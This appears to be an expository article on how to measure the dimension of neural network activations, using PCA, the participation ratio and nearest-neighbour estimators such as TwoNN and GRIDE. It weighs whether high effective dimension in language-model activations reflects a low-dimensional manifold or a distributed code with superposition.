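# High effective dimension in model activations: distributed code or manifold?

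## Ways of counting the dimensions of a model's activations

Each layer of a neural network takes a vector (a list of numbers), transforms it and passes the result to the next layer. A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds one vector per token at every layer. Researchers call this vector the activation, or hidden state. Its number of coordinates is the ambient dimension, D, which the model's designers choose before training. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) covers protein and image models with D between 480 and 2,560. For language models with several billion parameters, 4,096 is a common width.

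An activation is a point in a space with D axes. To study the geometry of a layer, researchers run thousands of inputs through the model, collect one activation for each, and examine the shape of the resulting cloud of points. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, used 10,000 sequences of words at a time and kept the activation of the last token, because in the models they tested only the last token's activation can depend on the whole sequence. Valeriani and colleagues instead averaged the activations over all positions in the sequence. Both methods give one cloud per layer.

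Two ways of measuring the dimension of a model's activations give very different numbers. The activations vary along many directions, often hundreds or thousands, but the distances between neighbouring activations look like distances in a space of perhaps ten or a few tens of dimensions. Some researchers conclude that the activations lie near a curved surface that has few degrees of freedom but bends through many directions (the manifold reading). Others conclude that the model stores many features, meaning properties of the input such as its topic or language, and adds them together in one vector, so that the many directions reflect the many features (the distributed-code reading). The two groups often mean different quantities by "dimension".

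### Counting directions of variance

One family of measures starts from the D × D covariance matrix of N activations, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together around the average activation. The matrix's eigenvectors, called principal components, are perpendicular directions in activation space. Each eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance of the activations along one of these directions, with λ₁ the largest by convention. Each direction's share of the total variance is pᵢ = λᵢ / Σλ. Measures of effective dimension summarize these shares in a single number, but differ in how much weight they give small eigenvalues.

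The PCA dimension (from principal component analysis) is the smallest number m of components whose shares add up to a chosen threshold:

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ ≥ 0.99.

Lee and colleagues use this 99% cut-off. Other thresholds are just as legitimate, and the answer can depend heavily on the choice.

The participation ratio (PR) needs no threshold:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ² = 1 / Σ pᵢ².

If m eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio (PR) is exactly m. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes PR as a soft count of the nonzero eigenvalues. The strict count is the rank of the matrix, which PR can never exceed. Adding one tiny eigenvalue to m equal ones raises the rank to m + 1 but barely changes PR.

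A third measure is exp(H), where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ is the entropy of the shares. It also equals m for m equal eigenvalues. For any spectrum, exp(H) lies between PR and the rank, because PR squares the shares, which reduces the influence of small ones more than the logarithm does.

When all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal, these measures agree, apart from the 1% of variance that the PCA threshold leaves out. Trouble starts when the eigenvalues fall off slowly with a long tail. Take the spectrum λᵢ = 1/i, so that the second direction has half the variance of the first, the third a third, and so on down to the last. With D = 4,096 the eigenvalues sum to about 8.9 and their squares to about 1.64, so PR is 8.9² / 1.64, or about 48. To reach 99% of the variance, though, takes about 3,750 components. The same calculation at two widths gives:

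| Measure, for eigenvalues 1/i | D = 1,024 | D = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 34 | 48 |
| exp(entropy) | about 180 | about 430 |
| PCA dimension, 90% of variance | about 480 | about 1,680 |
| PCA dimension, 99% of variance | about 950 | about 3,750 |

The same cloud therefore has 48 dimensions by PR and 3,750 by the 99% PCA dimension. The two measures also respond differently to width. The sum of 1/i² almost stops growing after a few dozen terms, while the sum of 1/i grows with the logarithm of D. PR therefore grows like the square of a logarithm, and a fourfold increase in width adds only 14 to it. The 99% PCA dimension is about D raised to the power 0.99, so it is almost proportional to D. Lee and colleagues report that the PCA dimension of language-model activations does grow in proportion to D. A long tail that follows the same simple rule at every width is enough to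 produce this growth, so it does not by itself show that wider models represent more things.

PR can also fail to reflect low-variance features. Chun and colleagues cite earlier work in which a number of components equal to PR typically accounts for 70 to 80% of the variance, but in the 1/i spectrum the top 48 components account for only half. Whatever the model may store in the other 4,048 directions hardly affects PR.

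### Intrinsic dimension

Covariance eigenvalues have a deeper limitation. They record how much variance each direction carries and nothing about how the points sit relative to one another. Consider a closed curve in 1,000 dimensions on which a single angle t fixes all the coordinates:

x(t) = (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 500t, sin 500t).

If t is equally likely to take any value, every coordinate has the same variance and no two are correlated, so all 1,000 eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are equal. PR is then 1,000, and the 99% PCA dimension is 990. A Gaussian cloud with equal variance in every direction has the same eigenvalues, even though locating a point in the cloud takes 1,000 numbers and locating a point on the curve takes only one, t.

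The intrinsic dimension (ID) separates these two cases. Informally, it is the number of independent coordinates needed to locate a point within a set, however the set bends in the surrounding space. Its formal versions include topological, Hausdorff, box-counting and correlation dimension, which all coincide for a smooth surface inside a larger space, according to *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025). Real activations come as a finite list of points, and Binnie and colleagues stress that the ID belongs to the distribution the points came from, not to the list itself. One can always draw a single curve through every point in a finite list and call the data one-dimensional. An estimate of the distribution's ID therefore rests on assumptions about how sharply its support may bend between samples.

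A cloud's dimension gap is the difference or ratio between an effective dimension of the cloud and its estimated ID. For the curve above, the true gap is a factor of a thousand.

Most work on activations estimates intrinsic dimension (ID) from distances to near neighbours. A smooth surface looks flat at close range, and in flat d-dimensional space the volume of a ball grows as its radius to the power d, so a ball with twice the radius should hold 2^d times as many points. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea using only two distances per point. Its estimator, TwoNN, has become a standard tool for neural networks.

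Let r₁ and r₂ be the distances from a data point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Suppose the points around it are scattered randomly with constant density ρ on a d-dimensional patch. The ball that reaches the first neighbour has volume v₁ = ω r₁^d, where ω is the volume of the unit ball in d dimensions. The shell between the first and second neighbours has volume v₂ = ω (r₂^d − r₁^d). A region of volume v is empty with probability exp(−ρv), so v₁ and v₂ are independent draws from an exponential distribution with rate ρ.

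Now divide one by the other. The constant ω cancels, and so does the unknown density, because a change in density rescales both volumes alike. What remains is

P(v₂/v₁ > s) = 1 / (1 + s).

The ratio of volumes equals μ^d − 1, where μ = r₂/r₁ is the ratio of distances. Substituting s = m^d − 1 gives

P(μ > m) = m^(−d).

This is a Pareto distribution whose exponent is the intrinsic dimension d. Given the distance r₂ to the second neighbour, the first neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂. The part of that ball within r₂/m of the centre takes up a fraction m^(−d) of the volume, so the first neighbour lies there with probability m^(−d).

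The estimate uses only one ratio per point, the distance to its second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to its nearest. The median ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.07 in ten and 1.014 in fifty. As the true dimension rises, the two neighbours become nearly equidistant, which makes these estimates more fragile.

To get a number out, write F(μ) for the fraction of points whose ratio is at most μ. Taking logarithms of the Pareto law gives −log(1 − F(μ)) = d · log μ. Facco and colleagues sort the observed ratios, compute F from their ranks, plot the left side against log μ and fit a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the estimate of d. One can also skip the plot and maximise the likelihood directly, which gives the formula in *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024):

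d = N / Σ log μᵢ.

Facco and colleagues tested the line fit on 2,500 points from sets of known dimension. It gave 14.09 for a 14-dimensional cube and 2.01 for the "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, so the rolling did not inflate the estimate. For a 20-dimensional set with very heavy tails it gave only 6.05, because a few points with huge ratios lowered the estimate. Discarding the 10% of points with the largest ratios raised this to 22.16 and barely changed the other two estimates. They made this discard their default.

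TwoNN is useful because it assumes little about the data. Density can vary across the data set and the surface can curve, as long as the density is nearly constant and the surface nearly flat out to each point's second neighbour. However, the estimate depends on the smallest distances in the data, which noise affects most.

### Using more neighbours

Two other estimators in common use extend the same reasoning to larger neighbourhoods. The older one, due to Levina and Bickel and usually labelled MLE for maximum likelihood estimation, predates TwoNN. It uses the distances r₁ to r_k from a point to its first k neighbours:

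d(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σ log(r_k / r_j) ]⁻¹, summing over j from 1 to k − 1.

This produces one estimate per point. As Binnie and colleagues recount, Levina and Bickel took the ordinary average over all points, and MacKay and Ghahramani later showed that the harmonic mean follows from the likelihood and does much better when k is small. With k = 2 and the harmonic mean, the formula becomes the TwoNN formula above. A larger k gives a steadier estimate at each point, but density and curvature must stay nearly constant over a larger patch. With k − 2 in place of k − 1, the variance is about d²/(k − 3), so with 20 neighbours the error is roughly a quarter of d before averaging over points.

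GRIDE, the generalised ratios estimator, keeps to two distances per point and takes them further out. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, worked out the distribution of the ratio μ between the distances to neighbour number n₂ and neighbour number n₁. In the form that *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) applies to language models, its density is

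f(μ) = d · (μ^d − 1)^(n₂ − n₁ − 1) / [ B(n₂ − n₁, n₁) · μ^((n₂ − 1)d + 1) ],

where B is the beta function, a normalising constant. Setting n₁ = 1 and n₂ = 2 gives back the TwoNN law. In general no closed formula for the best d exists, and a computer finds the maximum of the likelihood numerically.

Denti and colleagues were motivated by noise. They built a noisy spiral in which each point is generated from a single random number, and TwoNN estimated its dimension as 2.99. Using more distant neighbours reduces the effect of such small disturbances by averaging over them. A common practice is to set n₁ = k and n₂ = 2k, double k repeatedly, and look for a range of k over which the estimate is stable. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) selects k this way for each model it measures. The resulting estimate applies to a particular distance scale, and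 there may be no scale at which it is stable.

*A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) averages −log(log μ) over all points. For first and second neighbours, log μ follows an exponential distribution with rate d, so this average is log d plus a constant, about 0.577. The paper proves that the relation to log d stays linear for other pairs of neighbours and tunes the constants. All of these estimators assume, without testing it, that the data evenly fill a flat patch around each point. They also don't use D, and Binnie and colleagues point out that such estimators can return a value larger than the dimension of the space containing the data.

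### Manifolds, distributed codes and superposition

A manifold of dimension d is a set that looks like flat d-dimensional space near each of its points. The surface of a sphere is a manifold with d = 2, and the winding curve above is one with d = 1. The manifold hypothesis, which Lee and colleagues take as their starting point, holds that real high-dimensional data lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension. This hypothesis predicts a low ID estimate, but such an estimate is not enough to establish it.

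"Distributed" comes from a different tradition, where it contrasts with "local". In a local code, each feature has its own unit (a single coordinate of the activation), so one unit might be active for French text and another for mentions of dogs. In a distributed code, each feature is spread over many units, and each unit takes part in many features. Whether a code is local or distributed depends on the choice of axes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. If two features lie along the two axes of a plane, rotating the plane by 45 degrees makes each unit respond to both features. The features' directions are still perpendicular, and the rotation can be reversed without losing any information.

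Rotation changes neither the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix nor the distances between points. PR, the PCA dimension, the entropy measure and every nearest-neighbour estimator therefore give the same value for a local code and for its rotated, distributed copy, so no dimension count can show whether features are spread over units. That question may not even make much sense in the layers that most studies measure. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that some activations have no privileged axes. These include the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a language model adds its output, which is where Lee and colleagues measured.

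The distributed-code reading rests on a claim about how many features there are. Elhage and colleagues write an activation as a weighted sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, in which each W is the direction of one feature and each x is that feature's strength on the current input. They call it superposition when the features outnumber the dimensions. Only D directions can be mutually perpendicular in D dimensions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with D, so many more than D features can fit. The drawback is interference, since reading off one feature also picks up a little of the others. If most features are absent from most inputs, the interference is rare and superposition is worthwhile. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, separates superposition from what he calls composition, roughly the ability to describe many different inputs by combining a smaller set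 of features. The older literature used one term for both.

Shi and colleagues use a more exact definition, which requires that the features' directions overlap and that a single decoder can recover every feature's value to within a stated error. Their smallest example packs two features into one dimension. Each feature is on with probability p and otherwise off, and the activation is h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that assigns positive h to the first feature and negative h to the second fails only when both are on. This decoder explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is 99% at p = 0.01. The best linear decoder explains at most 50%, however rare the features are, so a feature can be present even when a linear decoder fails to recover it.

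In real models, nobody knows the features in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) estimates them by learning a large dictionary of directions and approximating each activation as a weighted sum of a few of those directions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes three SAEs trained on a middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million directions. In all three, an average of fewer than 300 directions were active per token, and their weighted sums explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

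These definitions do not conflict. The curve x(t) lies on a one-dimensional manifold, and it is also as distributed as a code can be, since its single degree of freedom moves all 1,000 coordinates at once. The definitions are also compatible when each activation is a sum of k active features out of a much larger number, each with a strength that varies smoothly. As long as the same k features stay active, the activation moves within a flat piece of at most k dimensions. Different inputs activate different features, so the whole cloud is a collection of such pieces, which together can span all D directions. The cloud's ID is at most k, its effective dimension may be close to D, and it is locally a manifold except where pieces cross. A nearest-neighbour estimator would return a value near k only if the sample were dense enough for a point's neighbours to share its active features, which is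 hard to achieve when the dictionary has millions of entries.

Both readings can thus account for a dimension gap, but they differ on how freely the model can combine its directions. If a few coordinates generate a curved surface, the many directions of variance depend on one another, so most combinations of values along them never occur, and pushing an activation in a straight line along one of them soon takes it off the surface. If the directions belong to separate features, the model can switch each one on or off more or less independently, and a moderate push along one of them should give an activation that some ordinary input could have produced.

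## The case that activations lie on a low-dimensional manifold

The manifold reading began with image classifiers. In 2019 Ansuini, Laio and colleagues measured the ID at each layer of convolutional networks trained to classify photographs. The ID rose through the early layers and fell again towards the output. As Valeriani and colleagues recount, the layers of such networks have between 10,000 and a million coordinates, yet the ID at the output was between 13 and 24 and correlated with the network's accuracy. The usual explanation is that photographs vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, and that a good classifier keeps only the variations that matter for its task. Its activations then lie on a surface with about as many dimensions as there are remaining variations.

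### Profiles across the layers of a transformer

Valeriani and colleagues made the same measurement on transformers, the design behind today's language models. They ran about 25,000 protein sequences through three sizes of ESM-2, a model trained to fill in missing amino acids. Within the first third of the layers, the TwoNN estimates rose to about 20, 25 and 32, from the smallest model to the largest. They then fell to between 5 and 7, stayed there for more than half of the network, and rose again near the output. This plateau did not grow with model size, even though the largest model has over five times as many coordinates as the smallest.

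The plateau value has some independent support. Facco and co-workers had earlier estimated 6 to 12 dimensions for protein sequences by comparing aligned sequences directly, without a neural network. If evolution varies a protein in roughly that many ways, the middle layers of ESM-2 seem to recover that number.

Image GPT, a transformer that generates pictures one pixel at a time, gave a similar curve on 90,000 photographs. Its ID peaked at 25, 28 and 32 for the three model sizes, then fell to about 22 in all of them, within the range Ansuini and colleagues found for classifiers. In both families, the curve was flat before training, the peak formed early in training, and the dip after it formed later. Valeriani and colleagues also found that the layers in the dip were best for recognising an image's category or a protein's distant relatives.

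The ID also peaks in language models. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied five models of about 7 billion parameters, each with 32 layers and D = 4,096. They took 50,000 passages of 20 tokens from each of three text collections and used GRIDE to estimate the ID of the last token's activation, choosing a number of neighbours at which the estimate was stable. The ID was in the tens at every layer. In four of the models, the peak started around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23.

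Two controls suggest that the peak reflects something the model has learned. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens, which preserved word frequencies but destroyed the text's meaning, the ID stayed low through all the layers. In Pythia, a family of models with public training snapshots, the peak was missing at the start of training and grew as training went on. The sample size and D don't change in either control, so they can't explain the peak.

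The two groups disagree about what the peak means. Valeriani and colleagues found the most meaningful representations after the ID had fallen, while Cheng and colleagues found them during the peak. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, small classifiers trained on the peak layers did best at spotting scrambled grammar and implausible sentences, and did badly at surface tasks such as recovering a sentence's length. They attribute part of the disagreement to method, since Valeriani and colleagues averaged over all tokens and tested for meaning with nearest neighbours. Both groups find that the ID is low, but they don't agree that lower is better. Language models with an earlier peak predicted text better (a rank correlation of 0.65 between the peak's starting layer and prediction error), though this rests on only 15 combinations of model and text collection.

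### A grammar with a known number of choices

Nobody knows how many degrees of freedom the intrinsic dimension (ID) should recover for ordinary text, so Lee and colleagues generated their own text from a grammar. It produces 17-word sentences with a fixed structure and twelve categories of word, such as nationality, job, colour and animal, each with 50 words. In the freest version, the twelve choices are independent. In the others, neighbouring words come as fixed pairs, triples or groups of four, which leaves six, four or three independent choices. With triples, "strong Thai doctor" and "calm French teacher" can occur, but "strong French doctor" cannot. Every version uses each word equally often, so only the combinations differ. They also made a copy of each version with the words in every sentence shuffled.

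They ran these sentences through seven sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and through Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. At every layer they computed the TwoNN estimate and the 99% PCA dimension from 10,000 sentences, and repeated this on five samples. They then fitted a straight line to each measure, averaged over layers, against the width D of the Pythia models. The slopes give the number of dimensions gained for each coordinate added to the model:

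| Text | Independent choices | PCA dimension per extra coordinate | TwoNN ID per extra coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent, single words | 12 | 0.46 | 0.0023 |
| Coherent, pairs | 6 | 0.43 | 0.0011 |
| Coherent, triples | 4 | 0.40 | 0.0009 |
| Coherent, groups of four | 3 | 0.36 | −0.0003 |
| Shuffled, single words | 12 | 0.62 | 0.0011 |
| Shuffled, groups of four | 3 | 0.61 | 0.0009 |
| The Pile (ordinary text) | unknown | 0.81 | 0.0017 |

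The PCA dimension is in the thousands and grows in proportion to D, while the ID is in the tens and barely changes. Lee and colleagues conclude that a language model spreads its activations over a number of linear directions proportional to its width, while the shape they form in any small region keeps the same low dimension. They borrow an explanation from Recanatesi and colleagues' work on predictive learning. A model that must predict its input has to distinguish a huge variety of inputs, which raises the number of linear directions, and find the few hidden factors that make prediction possible, which lowers the ID.

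On the Pile, the fitted line for the ID does rise with width, by nearly 6 between widths of 768 and 4,096, and the trend is statistically significant. That increase is tiny compared with the growth of the PCA dimension, but not compared with an ID in the tens.

Lee and colleagues also found that both the ID and the PCA dimension rise with the number of independent choices in the data. Shuffling collapses the ID to a narrow low range but raises the PCA dimension. They measured the surface variety of a data set by its size after compression with gzip, a standard file compressor. In the models with 410 million parameters or more, the rank correlation between this size and the PCA dimension was between 0.86 and 1. For the ID, it was close to zero in nearly every model. The collapse under shuffling first appears about 1,000 steps into training, just when the models' scores on language tasks begin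 to climb. They interpret these results to mean that the PCA dimension reflects form and the ID reflects meaning.

The ID can't be taken very literally as a count of the grammar's degrees of freedom. On coherent text the ID for twelve choices exceeded the ID for three by about 25, so the ID for twelve choices must itself be above 25, more than double the number of choices. This isn't so surprising, because a choice among 50 animals isn't a single continuous variable. The words have no natural order, and their activations may span up to 49 dimensions. Lee and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a manifold is, strictly, the wrong notion for a discrete set of sentences. The ID estimates what the manifold's dimension would be if the points had come from one. The experiment shows that the ID rises when the grammar gets freer, but not that it counts anything in particular.

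### How one degree of freedom can fill a hundred dimensions

The winding curve described earlier spreads the variance of a single degree of freedom evenly over 1,000 directions. A smaller version, built from 50 frequencies, shows how many points it takes to detect such a shape:

x(t) = (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 50t, sin 50t).

A curve with variance ½ in each of 100 uncorrelated directions has a participation ratio of 100 and an intrinsic dimension of 1. A Gaussian cloud with the same covariance has the same participation ratio, but its intrinsic dimension is 100.

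Distances between points do separate them, provided that the sample is dense enough. Take two points on the curve whose angles differ by u. Adding up the contributions of the 50 frequencies gives

|x(t + u) − x(t)|² = Σ 2(1 − cos ju) = 101 − sin(50.5u) / sin(u/2), with j running from 1 to 50.

For small u the distance is about 207u, so the curve is about 207 × 2π, or 1,300 units long. But every point on it lies only √50, about 7.1 units, from the centre, so the curve has to wind back and forth to fit. Once u passes 2π/101, about 0.062 radians, the distance stays between 9.4 and 11.1, whether the second point is slightly further along the curve or on the opposite side of the loop. Position along the curve can therefore be inferred from straight-line distance only within 0.062 radians on either side, a window covering about 2% of the loop.

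With 300 random points on the curve, each point has on average 6 others inside its window. An estimator that uses 20 neighbours has to take the other 14 from the rest of the loop, where the points are all about 10 units away. It then returns a dimension of about 4.

With a sample of 10,000, the window holds about 200 other points. The 20 nearest lie within a tenth of the window, where the curve is almost straight, so the dimension estimate is 1. The nearest neighbour is about 0.07 units away on the curve and about 7.5 units away in the Gaussian cloud, so the curve and the cloud are easy to tell apart.

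TwoNN needs fewer points. With 300 noise-free points it still returns about 1, because a point's first two neighbours usually fall inside the window. But suppose each coordinate carries a random error of 0.01, about 1.4% of its normal spread. Over 100 coordinates, these errors push any two points about 0.14 units apart. With 10,000 points, that is twice the distance to the nearest neighbour, so TwoNN mostly measures the noise and returns several dimensions. The twentieth neighbour is 1.3 units away, far enough for the noise not to matter. An analyst who doesn't know the noise level therefore wants to try larger neighbourhoods, and 300 points on this curve leave almost no room to do so.

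The example proves that the manifold reading is possible, but a manifold that bends this sharply becomes harder to sample as its dimension grows. Ten thousand points are plenty for one angle. If the data had two independent angles, each winding through its own 100 dimensions in this way, a point would have only about four others within the window for both angles. With three angles, it would usually have none. Estimates for language models reach ten or twenty dimensions or more. If activations lie on a surface of that dimension, a sample of 10,000 points can trace it only if it bends much more gently than this curve.

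### Measurements from 2026

Mabrok (2026) makes the hypothesis more exact in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, proposing that at each layer all the activations a model can produce lie on one smooth, connected manifold whose dimension is far below D. The claim covers only the layers after the input embeddings, because Robinson and colleagues had found with statistical tests that raw token embeddings do not form a manifold.

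Mabrok tested six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with widths from 768 to 2,048. In all six, the TwoNN estimate of intrinsic dimension peaked in the middle layers, at 19.2 to 22.1, or 1 to 3% of the width. Maximum likelihood estimates peaked higher, at 23 to 30, and fell to between 11 and 17 at the last layer. The results agreed closely across families, but the sample was small, at about 1,800 activations per layer. It also included every token of each passage, so some neighbours may be close because they come from the same few sentences.

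Mabrok also estimated curvature by fitting a flat patch to each activation's nearest neighbours and measuring the share of their variance that the patch misses. That share was around 0.00001 at every layer, which Mabrok interprets as a sign of a smooth surface. This is consistent with a shape that is nearly flat up close but winds on a larger scale, as the 50-frequency curve does. But any n points fit exactly inside a flat patch of n − 1 dimensions, so a small share is weak evidence of smoothness unless the neighbourhood holds many more points than the patch has dimensions.

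Other recent work follows a single model as it reasons, collecting one activation for each token it writes. Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, gathered more than 25,000 such trajectories from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on problems in law, science, code and mathematics. The ID was about 20 to 25 regardless of subject or model size. The number of components needed for 95% of the variance varied much more:

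| Subject | 95% PCA dimension, 8B model | 95% PCA dimension, 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 501 | 274 |
| Science | 237 | 235 |
| Mathematics | 501 | 501 |

Anderson interprets the drop for law as the larger model untangling its manifold, and reports that the ratio of global to local dimension for law fell from about 10 to about 1. The other figures don't support the final ratio, since 274 divided by 20 to 25 is between 11 and 14. The value 501 also appears in three of six cases, which could mean that the computation had an upper limit. The stable intrinsic dimension is the more useful result.

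*Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) similarly reports that reasoning trajectories concentrate on low-dimensional manifolds, while the embedding space in which they run has an ID close to D. *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2026) also finds TwoNN estimates of ID well below D, both for all trajectories together and for faithful and unfaithful reasoning separately.

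Trajectories are an awkward test of this reading, however, because a model's successive activations depend on one another and the samples can be small. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) applies a 20-neighbour estimator to at most 1,500 activations, from 50 school mathematics questions with up to 30 tokens each. A low ID in such a sample describes the paths the model took on those questions, which could be low-dimensional even if the full set of activations were not.

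### The ratio as a measure of curvature

If a shape is flat, its PCA dimension and its ID should roughly agree. On this logic, the ratio between them measures how strongly the shape bends. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues used the ratio this way in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (2024), which studied five large vision transformers run on 80,000 photographs. They measured the outputs of individual attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that move information between parts of the image, not the whole activation.

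In the early layers the 99% PCA dimension and the TwoNN estimate were close, and a single direction carried about half of the variance. Deeper in the network the TwoNN estimate rose and then fell, as in the earlier studies, but the PCA dimension kept rising. The ratio of the PCA dimension to the TwoNN estimate grew with depth in all five models, despite their different training. Basile and colleagues conclude that the early heads produce nearly flat sets of outputs and the later heads curved ones.

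A high ratio of PCA dimension to ID can come from curvature or from flat pieces that point in different directions. Suppose the outputs fall into ten groups, each filling a flat five-dimensional patch, and the ten patches are mutually perpendicular. The PCA dimension is then 50 and the ID is 5. The ratio is 10, as large as for many curved surfaces, even though every patch is flat. An image classifier might well produce this kind of structure in its later layers, where the ratio is highest. A high ratio therefore shows that the data don't lie on a single flat sheet, which is a weaker finding than curvature.

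### Does the growth with width support the reading?

Lee and colleagues' most striking result is that the PCA dimension grows with D while the intrinsic dimension stays constant. The growth in PCA dimension is weak evidence for a manifold, because a flat cloud with the 1/i spectrum shows the same growth.

The participation ratio (PR) points to the same tail of small eigenvalues. Lee and colleagues found that PR on coherent text was lower than the TwoNN estimate, but declined to interpret it because, they argued, an effective dimension cannot be smaller than the ID. That rule holds for the rank of the covariance matrix, but not for PR. A flat Gaussian cloud with the 1/i spectrum and D = 4,096 has an ID of 4,096 and a PR of 48. Their PR values mean that the directions carrying most of the variance (60 to 80% of it, in their data) are fewer than the estimated local coordinates. The gap of about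 a hundredfold between PCA dimension and ID disappears when PR is used instead of PCA dimension, so it comes entirely from directions with little variance.

The manifold reading is compatible with a long-tailed spectrum. Dividing the amplitude of each frequency j in the curve by √j makes the eigenvalues fall off as 1/j, in pairs, while the ID is still 1. Because a flat cloud and a curve can have the same spectrum, its shape is not evidence for or against either one. The remaining evidence is the second half of the result, that the ID stays in the tens at every width. The flat cloud's true ID would be D, which is roughly a hundred times higher in a model with D = 4,096.

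That does not settle the question, because the estimators are unreliable in high dimensions. With only 10,000 points, a nearest-neighbour estimate for the flat cloud would also fall far below 4,096. A fair test compares the estimated ID of the activations with the estimate for a flat cloud that has the same covariance and number of points. Shuffled text is not a suitable control, because shuffling the words raises the PCA dimension and so changes the covariance as well as the meaning.

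## The case that high dimension reflects a distributed code

Supporters of the manifold reading treat the many directions of variance as a by-product of bending. Supporters of the distributed-code reading take them at face value. Their argument has five steps:

1. The activations vary along hundreds or thousands of directions.
2. Points on a flat sheet of d dimensions vary along at most d directions, so the activations do not lie on a flat sheet of low dimension.
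3. Either the activations lie on a low-dimensional surface that bends through many directions, or the model has many features that vary separately.
4. Linear probes and SAEs find many separately readable directions. (A linear probe is a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates, fitted to predict some property of the input.)
5. Many separate features are therefore the better explanation.

Only the claim about flat sheets is certain, because it is linear algebra. The weakest step is inferring from readable directions that features vary separately, because a single degree of freedom can also produce many readable directions.

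Whether the activations are high-dimensional also depends on the measure, since those with PCA dimensions in the thousands had a low participation ratio in Lee and colleagues' data.

Noise is another possible source of high dimension, besides a bent surface or many features. Suppose the activations fill ten directions evenly, and faint random variation, 2% of the total variance, covers all 1,000 coordinates. The 99% PCA dimension rises from 10 to about 500, while PR rises only from 10 to 10.4. The noise would have to carry about 70% of the variance to push PR past 100. So noise could easily explain a large PCA dimension but is unlikely to explain a PR in the hundreds. A trained network normally gives the same activation for the same input, so "noise" here means variation that later layers ignore, such as remnants of the random initial weights.

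### Connectionism and the cortex

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart described distributed representations in 1986, as part of connectionism, a movement that modelled thought with networks of simple units instead of rules over symbols. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces today's interpretability research back to that work and to a second 1986 paper, in which Hinton showed that a network can learn distributed codes. Smolensky later worked out how such a code could hold structured data. His method multiplies a vector for each role in a sentence, such as subject or verb, by a vector for the word that fills it, then adds the products.

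The connectionists were interested in what a distributed code could hold, and the link to high dimension came mostly from neuroscience. Rigotti and colleagues analysed prefrontal cortex activity in monkeys during a memory task. According to *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex*, population activity has more dimensions when single neurons respond to nonlinear mixtures of conditions than when each neuron responds to one condition or to a weighted sum. They called this property mixed selectivity.

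A small example shows why nonlinear mixing is useful. Two conditions, a and b, each either 0 or 1, give four cases. Neurons that respond to a, to b or to a weighted sum of the two place these cases in a single plane, however many such neurons there are. A downstream neuron that splits the plane with a straight line can produce 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no labellings of the cases, but not "a and b differ" or its opposite. Adding a neuron that responds to the product ab lifts one case out of the plane, and a linear readout can then produce all 16. In general, the number of classifications available to a linear readout grows exponentially with dimension, which is why *Neural population coding* credits nonlinear mixtures with making diverse information easy to extract. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixed codes also store information more reliably,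 even without linear decoding.

In this example the extra dimension comes from mixing two variables. If a and b vary continuously, the points (a, b, ab) form a saddle-shaped surface, which is a two-dimensional manifold in three dimensions. The work on mixed selectivity is therefore good evidence that a network benefits from a high-dimensional code, but it does not favor an explanation with many separate features over one with a few features mixed nonlinearly.

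The best-known measurement of a cortical spectrum is similarly ambiguous. Stringer and colleagues showed natural images to mice while recording about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex. The variance along successive principal components fell as a power law with an exponent close to 1, roughly the 1/i spectrum from the first section. *The fractal brain* relates this long-tailed spectrum to a smooth manifold, halfway between an efficient code with no redundancy and a robust code with some.

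*Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports the same power law in macaques, although that recording covered only 166 neurons. Both groups used cross-validated PCA, which removes much of the noise by keeping only the variance that recurs when the animal sees the same image again. This method has no direct equivalent for a network that gives identical activations on every repeat. According to *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, other neuroscientists hold that the visual system reduces dimension stage by stage, until activity lies in a low-dimensional subspace that drives behaviour.

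### Ten thousand features in a thousand dimensions

A large dimension gap can also appear without any curvature. The distributed-code reading has an example of this that is as simple as the manifold reading's winding curve, in which one degree of freedom fills 1,000 directions.

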